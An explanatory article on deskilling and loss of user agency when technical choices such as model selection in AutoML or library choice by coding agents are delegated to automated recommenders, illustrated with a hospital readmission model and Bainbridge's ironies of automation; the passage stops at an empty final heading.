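# Deskilling and Loss of User Agency When Technical Choices Are Delegated to Automated Recommenders

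## What is handed over, and what skill and agency mean here

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, when people hand work over to a machine. Sociologists first debated it among factory and office workers, and researchers have since looked for it among pilots, doctors, accountants and programmers. A newer concern is about technical choices, which are decisions about how to do technical work, such as which algorithm, setting, statistical test or software library to use. Practitioners increasingly leave these choices to recommenders, automated systems that propose options or make the choice themselves. The worry is that practitioners may eventually lose the ability to tell a good choice from a bad one, even though they are still responsible for the result.

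### The readmission model

Suppose a hospital analyst wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Readmissions matter to hospitals because, as *Forecasting Hospital Readmissions with Machine Learning* explains, some national health systems, including that of the United States, publish readmission rates and use them in setting hospital payments. The analyst knows the records well but has little training in machine learning. They load a table of past hospital stays into an AutoML tool (automated machine learning, software that searches for a good combination of data preparation, algorithm and settings) and mark the column to predict. The tool tries many combinations and ranks them on a particular metric. In this example, the top-ranked model is a large set of decision trees with particular hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of each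 tree). The analyst accepts the algorithm, the settings and the metric, and the hospital starts phoning the patients with the highest scores.

According to the 2017 paper *Automating Construction of Machine Learning Models With Clinical Big Data*, building such a model by hand took hundreds to thousands of iterations, often too many for a limited budget, and hospitals struggled to recruit data scientists who could do the work. Without the tool, this analyst may realistically have no model at all.

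The choice of metric can change whether a model looks useful, even though it seems the least important of the three choices. *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence* covers 1,485,880 hospitalisations, of which 211,022, or 14%, led to a readmission within 30 days. A model that predicted "no readmission" for everybody would be right 86% of the time and useless. The study's own model reached an AUC of 0.76, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen readmitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-readmitted patient about 76% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.11, where lower is better. Giving every patient the same 14% probability would score about 0.12, so the model looks useful by AUC but barely better than a constant by Brier score. A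 hospital that only needs to decide whom to phone first can still use it, but one that plans its beds from the predicted probabilities probably can't. The tool's default metric determines how the model is judged unless the analyst thinks to question it.

Other recommenders take over other choices:

- An AutoML tool picks the data preparation, algorithm and hyperparameters for a dataset.
- A statistical-test adviser takes a description of the study design and the variables and names a test, say a Mann-Whitney test instead of a t-test.
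- A database tuner measures the queries that a database handles and adjusts its memory settings and indexes to speed them up.
- A coding agent writes, runs and changes software itself, and picks libraries and designs along the way.

The user at least sees the test adviser's choice, because that is all it outputs. But the coding agent chooses in the course of other work, so someone who asks for a feature may get it without ever learning that there were four libraries to choose from.

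### Advising, choosing with approval, and choosing and acting

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, had terms for this long before AutoML. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from that scale to present-day AI agents. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a machine can take over different stages of a task to different degrees. The four stages they named are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In the readmission case, these are pulling the patient records, fitting and scoring the candidate models, picking one, and using it on new patients. The analyst did the first stage by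 hand and fully automated the second, and the technical choice is made in the third.

For that third stage, the ten levels run from no help from the computer (level 1) to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person (level 10). They fall into three modes.

| Mode | Levels | In the readmission case |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | 2–4 | The tool lists the candidates, narrows them down or suggests one; the analyst picks a model and puts it into service. |
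| Choosing subject to approval | 5–6 | The tool selects a model and installs it when the analyst clicks "accept" (5), or unless the analyst objects within a set time (6). |
| Choosing and acting | 7–10 | The tool retrains every month and swaps in the new model; the analyst gets a notice afterwards, or on request, or not at all. |

The seemingly small difference between level 4 and level 5 may matter a good deal, because the analyst still has to act on the suggestion at level 4 but only has to click at level 5.

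Later papers have adapted the scale to technical work. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) reduces it to five levels and applies them across ten stages and 43 sub-tasks of a data science project, so "using AutoML" can mean handing over two of the 43 or nearly all of them. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020) ranks whole systems from level 0, where people write all the software, to level 6, where the machine does everything from formulating the task to recommending what to do about the result. It placed DataRobot, H2O and Auto-WEKA, well-known tools of the time, at level 3, and observed that higher-level systems are easier for people without machine-learning expertise to use. *Fits and Starts* (2021), which looks at AutoML users in companies, similarly concluded that people with less technical expertise would rely much more on full automation, while regulation and company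 practice still required human oversight throughout. The people who hand over the most work are therefore likely to be those least equipped to oversee it.

For coding agents, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone and turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step, or needs a sign-off. The paper places the coding agent Devin at this level and lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. A library choice that nobody has marked as risky would go through without approval.

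### Knowing what and knowing how

Psychologists commonly divide skill into declarative knowledge, such as definitions, rules and examples, and procedural knowledge, the partly tacit ability to carry out a task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) applies this division to automated office work.

Data leakage illustrates the difference between declarative and procedural knowledge. Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested on information that will not be available when it is used, which makes the model look better than it is. An analyst with declarative knowledge can define leakage and give an example. One with procedural knowledge can look through 300 columns and remove the one that clerks fill in only after a patient has come back. Someone may pass an exam on leakage but miss it in a real table, while an experienced analyst may spot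 it immediately without being able to define it precisely. A written test can therefore fail to detect a decline in the ability to catch faults.

The definition of "AI critical appraisal" in *AI In Dental Education* suggests that checking a recommender depends on the other two skills. It describes appraisal as the ability to evaluate a particular AI output against the clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own independent reasoning. The last comparison requires a clinician who can still reason through the case alone.

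### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person once had. Skill non-formation is the failure to acquire an ability because the machine did the work that would have taught it. Deskilling covers both. Learning a wrong method from wrong recommendations is a separate harm, because the person does acquire something. For example, an analyst who has only seen models ranked by plain accuracy may come to believe that this is how models should be ranked.

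Medical writers call these three outcomes "deskilling", "never-skilling" and "mis-skilling", terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing together. The paper also points out that expertise is uneven within one person, so an experienced clinician can meet a condition for which they have hardly any mental template. Similarly, an analyst with ten years of regression experience may be a beginner at tuning decision trees, and could lose their skill at regression while never learning to tune trees.

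The three also differ in how easy they are to notice. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, point out that skill loss is visible when people are compared with their own earlier performance, whereas a skill that never formed leaves no decline to detect. Mis-skilling looks like learning, and they expect it to be hard to repair because people have to suppress the wrong method before the right one can settle.

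Tsim and colleagues review the evidence in medicine and find direct clinical evidence for deskilling, though none specific to medical education. For never-skilling in trainees they find no direct evidence, only a conceptual model built on signals from other fields. For mis-skilling they cite a randomised trial in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and in which confidence stopped tracking correctness. The trial shows that students followed bad advice while it was on the screen. To show that they had learned a bad method, it would have to test them later without the explanations. Tsim and colleagues themselves describe this line of research as testing a single interaction between learner and AI.

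None of the three is always harmful. Tsim and colleagues repeat the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery had become standard, never learned to operate without it and do not need to. For Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, losing a skill becomes a problem when people are still accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in when the automation fails. The hospital analyst is in that position.

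### Braverman's deskilling

Deskilling also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman described the removal of skill from work as something managers do on purpose. He started from the principle of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that an employer who splits a job into simple parts can buy the labour for those parts for less than the labour of one person able to do the whole job. On one slaughterhouse line Braverman cites, work on the hide alone was divided into nine positions at eight rates of pay. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, turned this principle into a system. In Braverman's reading, Taylor's first principle makes the labour process independent of the workers' skills, and his second separates conception (working out how to do the job) from execution.

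Taylor's best-known work on a skilled trade resembles hyperparameter search. A machinist at a lathe had to account for twelve variables, among them the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed. Taylor ran experiments for 26 years, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and reduced the results to a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it instead of using their own judgement.

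Braverman's thesis concerns employers, wages and the distribution of knowledge across a workforce, and it doesn't require any individual to forget anything. A firm can replace a machinist with a cheaper operative while the machinist keeps all his skills. The hospital analyst, however, can lose skill while keeping the same job and salary, without any manager intending it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term "skill erosion" to avoid confusing the two processes. Both can occur together. If the hospital responds to AutoML by hiring cheaper analysts who have never had to choose an algorithm, a managerial strategy of the kind Braverman described produces skill non-formation.

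He argued that a rise in the average level of skill, which others attributed to mechanisation, can hide a split in which engineers understand more of the process and everyone else understands less. A similar split could exist between the people who build AutoML tools and the people who use them.

### Who decides, who could change it, who can give the reason

Agency is a user's power to make, understand and change the choices they are responsible for. In a given case, it depends on who decides, who could change the decision, and who can explain the reason for it.

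In the readmission case, the tool selected the model and the analyst approved it, but the software's developers had already chosen the default metric. The analyst had permission to change the decision, but in practice they would need to know what else to ask for. They can report that the model came top of the list as the reason for choosing it. That is a reason to trust the tool, but it does not explain why the list ranked models by AUC.

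Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and warn of arrangements in which the human keeps only nominal authority. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the worst case, where people without meaningful control stay in the delegation chain merely to absorb the blame. The scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* helps distinguish how much power users have to change a decision. A user in the collaborator role can edit the agent's work freely and take over at any point. A user in the observer role has activity logs and an emergency off switch, and so can stop a bad choice but cannot replace it with a better one.

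The ten-level scale does not directly measure agency. An expert who chooses the metric, removes the suspicious columns and then lets the tool retrain and install models overnight is using a high level of automation but has given up little agency. A beginner who always takes the top suggestion from a tool that only advises has given up nearly all of it. The difference is skill, because without it the power to change a decision is mostly a formality. The feeling of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is distinct from agency itself, and the beginner may well have it.

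### The chain as a hypothesis

The worry is that delegating choices creates a self-reinforcing cycle. Analysts who accept recommendations get less practice at choosing, and they check the tool less as it keeps turning out to be right. With less practice and less checking, they know less and so become worse at judging faults. Weaker judgement would then make the tool even more attractive.

Parts of this have credible support, though most of it is cautiously worded. The FAA's *Automation*, design guidance from the US aviation regulator, warns that less active involvement may harm users' understanding and, in the long term, lead them to lose knowledge or skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues derive a similar loop from interviews at a single accounting firm. Tomašev and colleagues, who trace the problem to Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, worry that a person could delegate a task but no longer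 be able to judge the outcome. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

Any of the links could fail. The analyst might spend the saved hours studying the data and learn more about leakage than manual tuning would have taught. The hospital might require a second person to check every model, no matter how reliable the tool has been. Knowledge might fade too slowly to matter, or the faults might be obvious enough for anyone to spot.

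If the chain holds, an analyst who has accepted the tool's choices for two years should miss a leaking column more often than a colleague who started out equally skilled and kept choosing by hand. Starting skill matters because people with less expertise are more inclined to delegate, so a simple survey of who misses faults would show the predicted gap even if the tool had never weakened anyone's skills.

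## How recommenders make technical choices and where they go wrong

An AutoML tool picks whatever scores best in its own tests, so its choice is only as good as the data, metric and tests it works with. A coding agent usually has no score for comparing libraries. Its choice depends on the code its language model learned from, the project it is working in and the instructions it gets. The two go wrong in different ways, and users need different knowledge to notice each kind of fault.

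### How an AutoML tool searches

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, pointed out that researchers had treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of its settings as separate problems. They combined the two and called the result the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

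Here 𝒜 is the list of algorithms, Λ⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of possible settings for the j-th algorithm, and ℒ is the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. The tool tests each candidate by cross-validation. It splits the data into k parts, trains the candidate on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. It then picks the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss.

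Auto-WEKA's list had 39 classification algorithms, and some of them could wrap or combine others, so trying everything was out of the question. Thornton and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead, which works like this:

1. Train and score a few candidates, and record the settings and loss of each.
2. Fit a second, cheap model to that record. It predicts the loss of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
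3. Pick the candidate with the largest expected improvement, E[max(c_min − c, 0)], where c_min is the lowest loss so far and c is the candidate's unknown loss.
4. Train and score that candidate, add it to the record, and go back to step 2 until time runs out. Then return the candidate with the lowest loss.

Suppose the best error so far is 20%. One candidate will almost certainly reach 19%, an expected improvement of one point. Another is equally likely to reach 16% or 28%. Its average of 22% is worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is two points (half of four), so the tool tries it first. One of the two search methods in Auto-WEKA also picked every second candidate at random, in case the fast model it used to predict errors was misleading.

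The search goes faster if it starts from good candidates. According to *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML tools, the open-source tool auto-sklearn originally found the earlier datasets most similar to the new one and started with the pipelines (combinations of data preparation, algorithm and settings) that had done best on them. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020) dropped this approach in *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*. Computing the comparison statistics had taken so long that they failed one track of a competition, and many of the statistics were undefined for categories or missing values, which are both common in hospital records.

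They replaced it with a fixed portfolio. They ran Bayesian optimisation on many earlier datasets, collected the best pipelines, and built a short list from them, adding at each step the pipeline that most reduced the error across all those datasets. On a new dataset, the tool tries the whole list in order before it searches further. The first candidates for the readmission table would therefore be pipelines chosen before the hospital exported it. This is a sensible way to save time, but it uses no medical knowledge.

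### Where the search does well

Without AutoML, people often wouldn't tune their models carefully by hand. Thornton and colleagues observed that many users pick an algorithm by reputation or intuitive appeal and leave the settings at their defaults. Their tool, Auto-WEKA, often did much better on 21 datasets than the standard automated methods for selecting and tuning algorithms. AutoML tools have improved a lot since then. Across 39 datasets, Feurer and colleagues got substantially better results from Auto-sklearn 2.0 in ten minutes than from the first version in an hour.

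Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran a much larger comparison, with 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and about 25 million trained models. They tested most kinds of model with the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The best results came from combining tuned models of several kinds, which an AutoML tool does routinely and few people would attempt by hand. They used one such tool, AutoGluon, with four hours of training, to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve. (Erickson works at Amazon Web Services, which makes AutoGluon.)

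These studies compare automated methods with each other, so they only indirectly support the claim that automation beats a person. *AutoMind* (2025) does compare a data-science agent with people, and the agent beat 39% or 41% of the human entrants in a set of past machine-learning competitions, depending on its language model. However, competition entrants are harder to beat than hospital analysts, and the language models used are now well out of date. The gain from tuning also varies. Garouani (2025), in *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection*, notes that tuned settings do not always beat a package's defaults.

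Automated search seems hard to beat on a well-defined table, but Erickson and colleagues needed a lot of work to find such tables. They kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier research. Software could remove duplicates and datasets of the wrong size, but a person had to judge whether each remaining dataset posed a real prediction task, whether earlier processing had leaked the answer, and whether a random split suited it. The researchers excluded data with time dependence or several rows per subject, and a hospital table with repeat stays over several years has both. The best evidence for automated search therefore comes from tables where experts had already made decisions that the hospital analyst may not realise they have to make.

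### What the formula leaves to the user

The CASH formula takes several decisions as given. If the analyst doesn't make them before the search starts, the tool's defaults or the shape of the exported table will determine them.

| Decision | What can go wrong in the readmission model | Knowledge that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Target (the column to predict) | The column counts planned returns, such as a scheduled second operation, so nurses phone patients who were always going to come back. | Which returns are planned, and which ones a phone call might prevent |
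| Metric (ℒ) | Plain accuracy favours a model that finds nobody. | How rare readmission is, and what a missed patient costs compared with a wasted call |
| Data (D) | The table includes a field that clerks fill in after the patient returns. | When each field gets its value, and why |
| Search space (𝒜 and Λ) | The tool tries only large combinations of models, but the doctors need one they can read. | What other kinds of model exist, and what the people using the model need from it |
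| Split (training and validation parts) | Stays by the same patient land on both sides. | That stays by one patient resemble each other, and that hospital practice changes over time |

Most of the knowledge in the right-hand column is about hospitals. A ward clerk could spot the problem with the billing field without knowing what a decision tree is, while a machine-learning expert from outside the hospital might well miss it.

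Developers also change these decisions between versions. *AMLB* reports that Auto-sklearn 2 dropped most data preparation and every algorithm that does not learn iteratively, so an analyst who only upgraded the tool would be searching a different set of options. Feurer and colleagues acknowledged that AutoML removes low-level decisions but creates high-level ones, such as how to validate candidates and how to divide the time between them. They automated those too, using results from earlier datasets. This probably helps with the time budget, but a tool can't choose the right way to split the data if nothing in the table marks which hospital stays belong to the same patient.

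#### Ninety per cent accurate and no use

All the hospital numbers from here on are illustrative. Of 10,000 past stays, 1,000 (10%) ended in a readmission. Model A predicts "no" for everyone, like the useless model described earlier, so it is 90% accurate but identifies none of the readmitted patients. Model B flags 1,500 patients, 600 of whom return. It misses 400 and raises 900 false alarms, so it makes 1,300 errors and is 87% accurate. A tool that ranks by accuracy puts A first, even though B identifies 60% of the patients who return.

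This could happen with a real tool. Auto-WEKA minimized the misclassification rate, the share of wrong answers, so it would rank A above B. Erickson and colleagues score two-class problems by AUC, where a model that gives everyone the same prediction gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. An analyst who knows that only one patient in ten comes back can spot the problem quickly, because a model would be 90% accurate if it predicted that no one comes back.

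#### The billing field

Now suppose the table has a field called "follow-up billing code". Clerks fill it in when they process a second stay, so it has a value for 950 of the 1,000 readmitted patients and is blank for everyone else. This is data leakage, because the field is still blank on the day of discharge, when the model has to make its prediction.

Any reasonable algorithm will learn to use this field. A model that uses it ranks those 950 patients above everyone who stayed home. If it ranks the other 50 with an AUC of 0.70, its overall AUC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 0.98. But when the hospital uses the model, the field is blank for every patient. In the training data, only 50 of the 9,050 patients with a blank field came back, so the model gives a typical patient a risk of about 0.6% when the true figure is 10%. If nurses phone only patients with a predicted risk above 10%,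 they will phone almost nobody.

More searching makes the problem worse, because the candidate models that rely most on the billing field get the lowest loss. Cross-validation and a final test on rows from the same export don't help, because the field is present in all of that data. The hospital would have to test the model on records as they stood at discharge.

An analyst who knew the billing process would find the fault sooner because they would recognise the field by name, and one who knew the research would distrust the score because the published model described earlier reached only 0.76. An analyst with neither kind of knowledge would see only an excellent result. Experienced researchers can miss leaks too. Erickson and colleagues point to leaks in datasets that researchers had been using to compare algorithms.

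#### The same patient on both sides

The split can leak information even when every field is legitimate. Say the 10,000 stays belong to 6,000 patients. A random split puts many patients' first stay in the training data and their second in the validation data. A flexible model can then learn the combination of age, postcode and diagnoses that identifies one person, so some of its correct validation predictions are effectively memorised. It might score 0.80 in validation but 0.72 on patients it has never seen. A user has to know about this problem to fix it, but the fix is easy: all of a patient's stays go on the same side of the split, and the validation data come from later years than the training data.

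The search itself adds a smaller distortion. When a tool picks the best of several hundred noisy scores, that score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Feurer and colleagues therefore keep a test set out of the search and use it once, at the end.

### How a coding agent picks a library

If the analyst asks a coding agent for a web page that shows each patient's risk, the agent has to choose a web framework, a database and a login method. Usually several options would pass the same tests, so testing doesn't determine which one to choose.

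The first influence is training data. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections that include public code. If most Python web servers in that code use the framework Flask, a model asked for a Python web server is likely to import Flask. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* found no preferred framework in the standing instructions that Anthropic gives its agent Claude Code. The instructions direct the agent to use the project's existing libraries and follow its patterns. An empty project has neither, so the choice depends largely on the training data.

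Ong also lists channels that tool makers use to influence the choice. Tool makers publish documentation in formats that suit language models, connections that give an agent direct access to their product, and files of rules that a developer can install with one command. The web-hosting company Vercel offers a file with more than 40 rules. A developer who installs such a file may not realise that it could also affect which products the agent picks. Ong's employer, Amplifying, sells tool makers private benchmarks of how their products fare with coding agents, so it gains if tool makers believe these channels matter. Ong hasn't measured each channel's effect separately.

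Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested how much defaults, existing code and instructions each influence coding agents' choices. In each of 5,625 trials, they asked one of four recent agents to add a feature. The agent could write it in either of two ways that passed the tests, such as returning an ID as a number or as text.

- With no relevant code to copy, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials, even though they came from two companies.
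- When all the existing code did the opposite, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. Location mattered a great deal: three examples in files for the same part of the program produced 96% adoption, and three in files for a neighbouring part produced 4%.
- When a written rule contradicted all the existing code, the agents followed the rule and passed the tests in 59 of 60 trials. A code example without a stated rule worked in only 38 of 60.

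These were small matters of style and structure, and the prompt in the second group of trials told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the results may not fully apply to choosing a library. Still, they suggest that users can strongly influence what an agent does if they know what to ask for. A single line such as "split the data by patient" would probably be enough. Without it, an agent extending a project that already splits at random will probably repeat the mistake and make it look like a convention.

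### What language models have picked

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most, which handle numerical work, tables and charts. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. This is limited evidence of a bad choice, because a task can have more than one good solution and the prompt required an external library. Twist and colleagues also see a lack of variety in the 32 to 39 libraries that each model used, but the reference solutions used only 34.

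Their results on programming languages are harder to explain away. They asked models for the first code of five projects where speed or low-level control matters, including a trading platform that must react quickly. Python is a poor fit for these projects, yet it was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. The models often recommended better languages than they used. When the researchers asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of 40 cases. So an analyst can't learn what a model will use by asking what it recommends, although a mismatch between the two would be a useful warning.

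That study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on single prompts rather than as agents. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave the agent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects, using three models from late 2025 and early 2026. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

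For some tasks, the agent nearly always chose the same product. GitHub Actions made up 94% of its picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe made up 91% for payments. In 12% of cases overall, the agent wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product. It did so for 69% of feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) and for every login system in the Python project. A home-made login is a serious security decision for a page that displays patient records. To notice that decision, a user needs some knowledge of how logins fail and of whether the hospital already has a login service that the page should use.

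The choices also changed from one model to the next. For database access in the JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the library Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always picked the newer Drizzle. Each figure rests on at most 15 responses, but the shift is large. For background jobs in the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery, which passes them to separate worker programs. Opus 4.6 never chose Celery, and most often chose a feature that runs jobs inside the web server, where a restart can lose them. An analyst would need to know this before relying on that feature for overnight risk scores. These results suggest that a routine model upgrade can change a project's design without anyone deciding to change it. They also don't fit the idea that language models simply favour old tools.

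Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data, and that they used Claude Code itself to extract the choices from its responses. The company's commercial interest is also a reason to read its summaries with care. Ong later wrote that a home-made solution was the top pick in 12 of 20 categories, but in the report's figures it leads in only three.

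Choices like these are also rarer in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents submitted to 1,832 public projects. Only 1.3% added a new library to the project's list of dependencies. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than in the earlier tests, but much of this variety presumably comes from the projects, since an agent that imports a library already in the project is repeating somebody else's decision. The concern about defaults therefore applies mainly to new projects, where one request can settle the design for years.

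It is still unknown whether agents concentrate on a few libraries when they have a free choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study protocol, proposes to test this by telling two agents to use an external library without naming one. The choice will count as consistent if, at most decision points, the same library gets more than half the picks for both agents and both programming languages.

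### When the popular choice is the right one

Language models write better code with tools that are common in their training data, which is a good reason to choose those tools. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% on the first attempt in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which are much less common. It did nearly as well in Go (77%) and Rust (71%) as in Python, so performance seems to drop sharply only in very obscure languages. In a second test on 17 small applications, agents using popular combinations of frameworks often succeeded within one to three attempts. With less common combinations, many tasks took more than five attempts or failed.

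Gu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which popular tools get better AI support and so become more popular. They told the models which language or framework to use in their experiments, so the results measure how well models work with each one, not which ones the models would choose. The results also don't show that developers switch tools because of differences in AI support, and Gu and colleagues say that separating the effect of AI from existing popularity is an open question.

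Popularity is only a rough guide to how well a model will use a library. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored the code that six models wrote with 170 Python libraries. About 11% of the pairs of similar libraries showed significant gaps in quality, and which library was better often depended on the model. In their main example, GPT-4o's code for converting a map file to another coordinate system scored 90 out of 100 with GDAL and 49 with Shapely, which has a similar number of users. But Shapely is a geometry library that doesn't read map files by itself, so part of the gap probably comes from asking for the wrong tool. A user who knows the libraries only by name could easily make that request, and a model left to choose might have done better.

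For the readmission project, the defaults are mostly fine. The table fits in a computer's memory, speed hardly matters, and the analyst's colleagues can get help with Python and pandas almost anywhere. An expert would probably make the same choice, but would also know what would make it wrong, such as a table a thousand times larger or a need to score patients within milliseconds.

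## Bainbridge's ironies of automation and how far they apply

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the best-known argument that automation can undermine the people who supervise it. She was writing mainly about process plants, where a computer kept the process on target and an operator had to step in if something went wrong. She argued that operators can do this well only if they are already controlling the plant, which automation prevents. She relied on reasoning, other people's studies and examples from industry rather than her own experiments. The steps of her argument don't all apply equally to choosing an algorithm or a library. A plant can get out of control in seconds, whereas an analyst can usually think about a model for a week and replace it if it turns out badly.

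### The tasks left over

Bainbridge began with designers who see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping people do them. She also warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

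AutoML fits this description well. The search chooses the algorithm and its settings, which leaves the analyst the decisions that the CASH formula takes as given, such as the metric and the split. Automation can also make the hard part harder. An analyst who prepares the readmission table by hand has to decide what to do about the blanks in the follow-up billing field, and may well ask why it is blank for nearly everyone. If a tool handles missing values automatically, the analyst loses a good opportunity to find the leak.

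The hospital analyst has one advantage over the plant operator. The decisions the recommender leaves to the analyst mostly require knowledge of the hospital, which the analyst already has.

### Taking over in a hurry

When automation fails, an operator may have to take control by hand. Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced operator. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

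Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act immediately can't do that.

Most of this doesn't apply to the readmission model. If it fails, the hospital can stop using the call list and return to what the nurses did before, and the analyst can spend days finding out why. This is consistent with Bainbridge's reasoning. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and she concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

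There are exceptions. A database tuner that changes the settings of a busy system can cause an outage that somebody has to fix within minutes. Slow choices can also be hard to undo. After the hospital replaces a bad model, it still can't go back and phone the patients whom the model missed. A developer who takes over a coding agent's program has to work out why it is built as it is, much like an operator arriving for a shift, though this may take the developer weeks.

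### Knowledge without practice

Bainbridge's argument about knowledge depends much less on speed. An operator who faces an unfamiliar fault has to invent a new strategy, which requires a good understanding of the process. She argued that people who only mind a machine will lack this understanding, because how easily people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it, and because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. She expected people who had only classroom teaching to understand little of it and remember less. Following a computer's advice doesn't help much either, because the operator gets no practice in working out what to do.

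An analyst who accepts the top-ranked model gets as little practice as the operator of an automated plant, and worse feedback. Operators often see within seconds whether an action worked, but the analyst has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back and may never learn how a different model would have performed.

But an AutoML tool can provide feedback that manual work doesn't. Its ranking shows how dozens of candidate models performed on the same table, more than most people would try by hand. An analyst who guesses the order before looking, then asks why the guess was wrong, could learn a lot about algorithms in an afternoon. They would learn much less about leakage, because models that exploit it rank higher. Whether delegation deprives people of feedback therefore depends on the skill in question and on what they do with the tool's output.

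Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, an organisation could see good results for years and conclude that its supervisors don't need manual experience. The same could happen in a data science team whose senior members tuned models by hand before they had AutoML. The hospital analyst never tuned models by hand and so, like Bainbridge's later generations, never developed the skills in the first place.

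### Watching a quiet system

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

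The half-hour limit on attention has little bearing on technical choices, because an analyst doesn't have to monitor an AutoML tool continuously and can review each recommendation while fresh. Bainbridge's remark that operators can fill in logs mindlessly is more relevant, since an approval form that asks for the model's AUC can be completed the same way. She also said that operators won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. That could also be true of a monthly recommendation, but the cause would be trust in the tool rather than tired attention, and later experiments on complacency test it more directly.

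Bainbridge's warning about hidden faults does apply to automated recommenders. Automatic control can compensate for a developing problem so well that nobody notices it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a hospital laboratory stops sending blood results, a tool that fills in missing values with averages will keep producing plausible risk scores, while a cruder program would crash and alert somebody.

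### Judging a better decider

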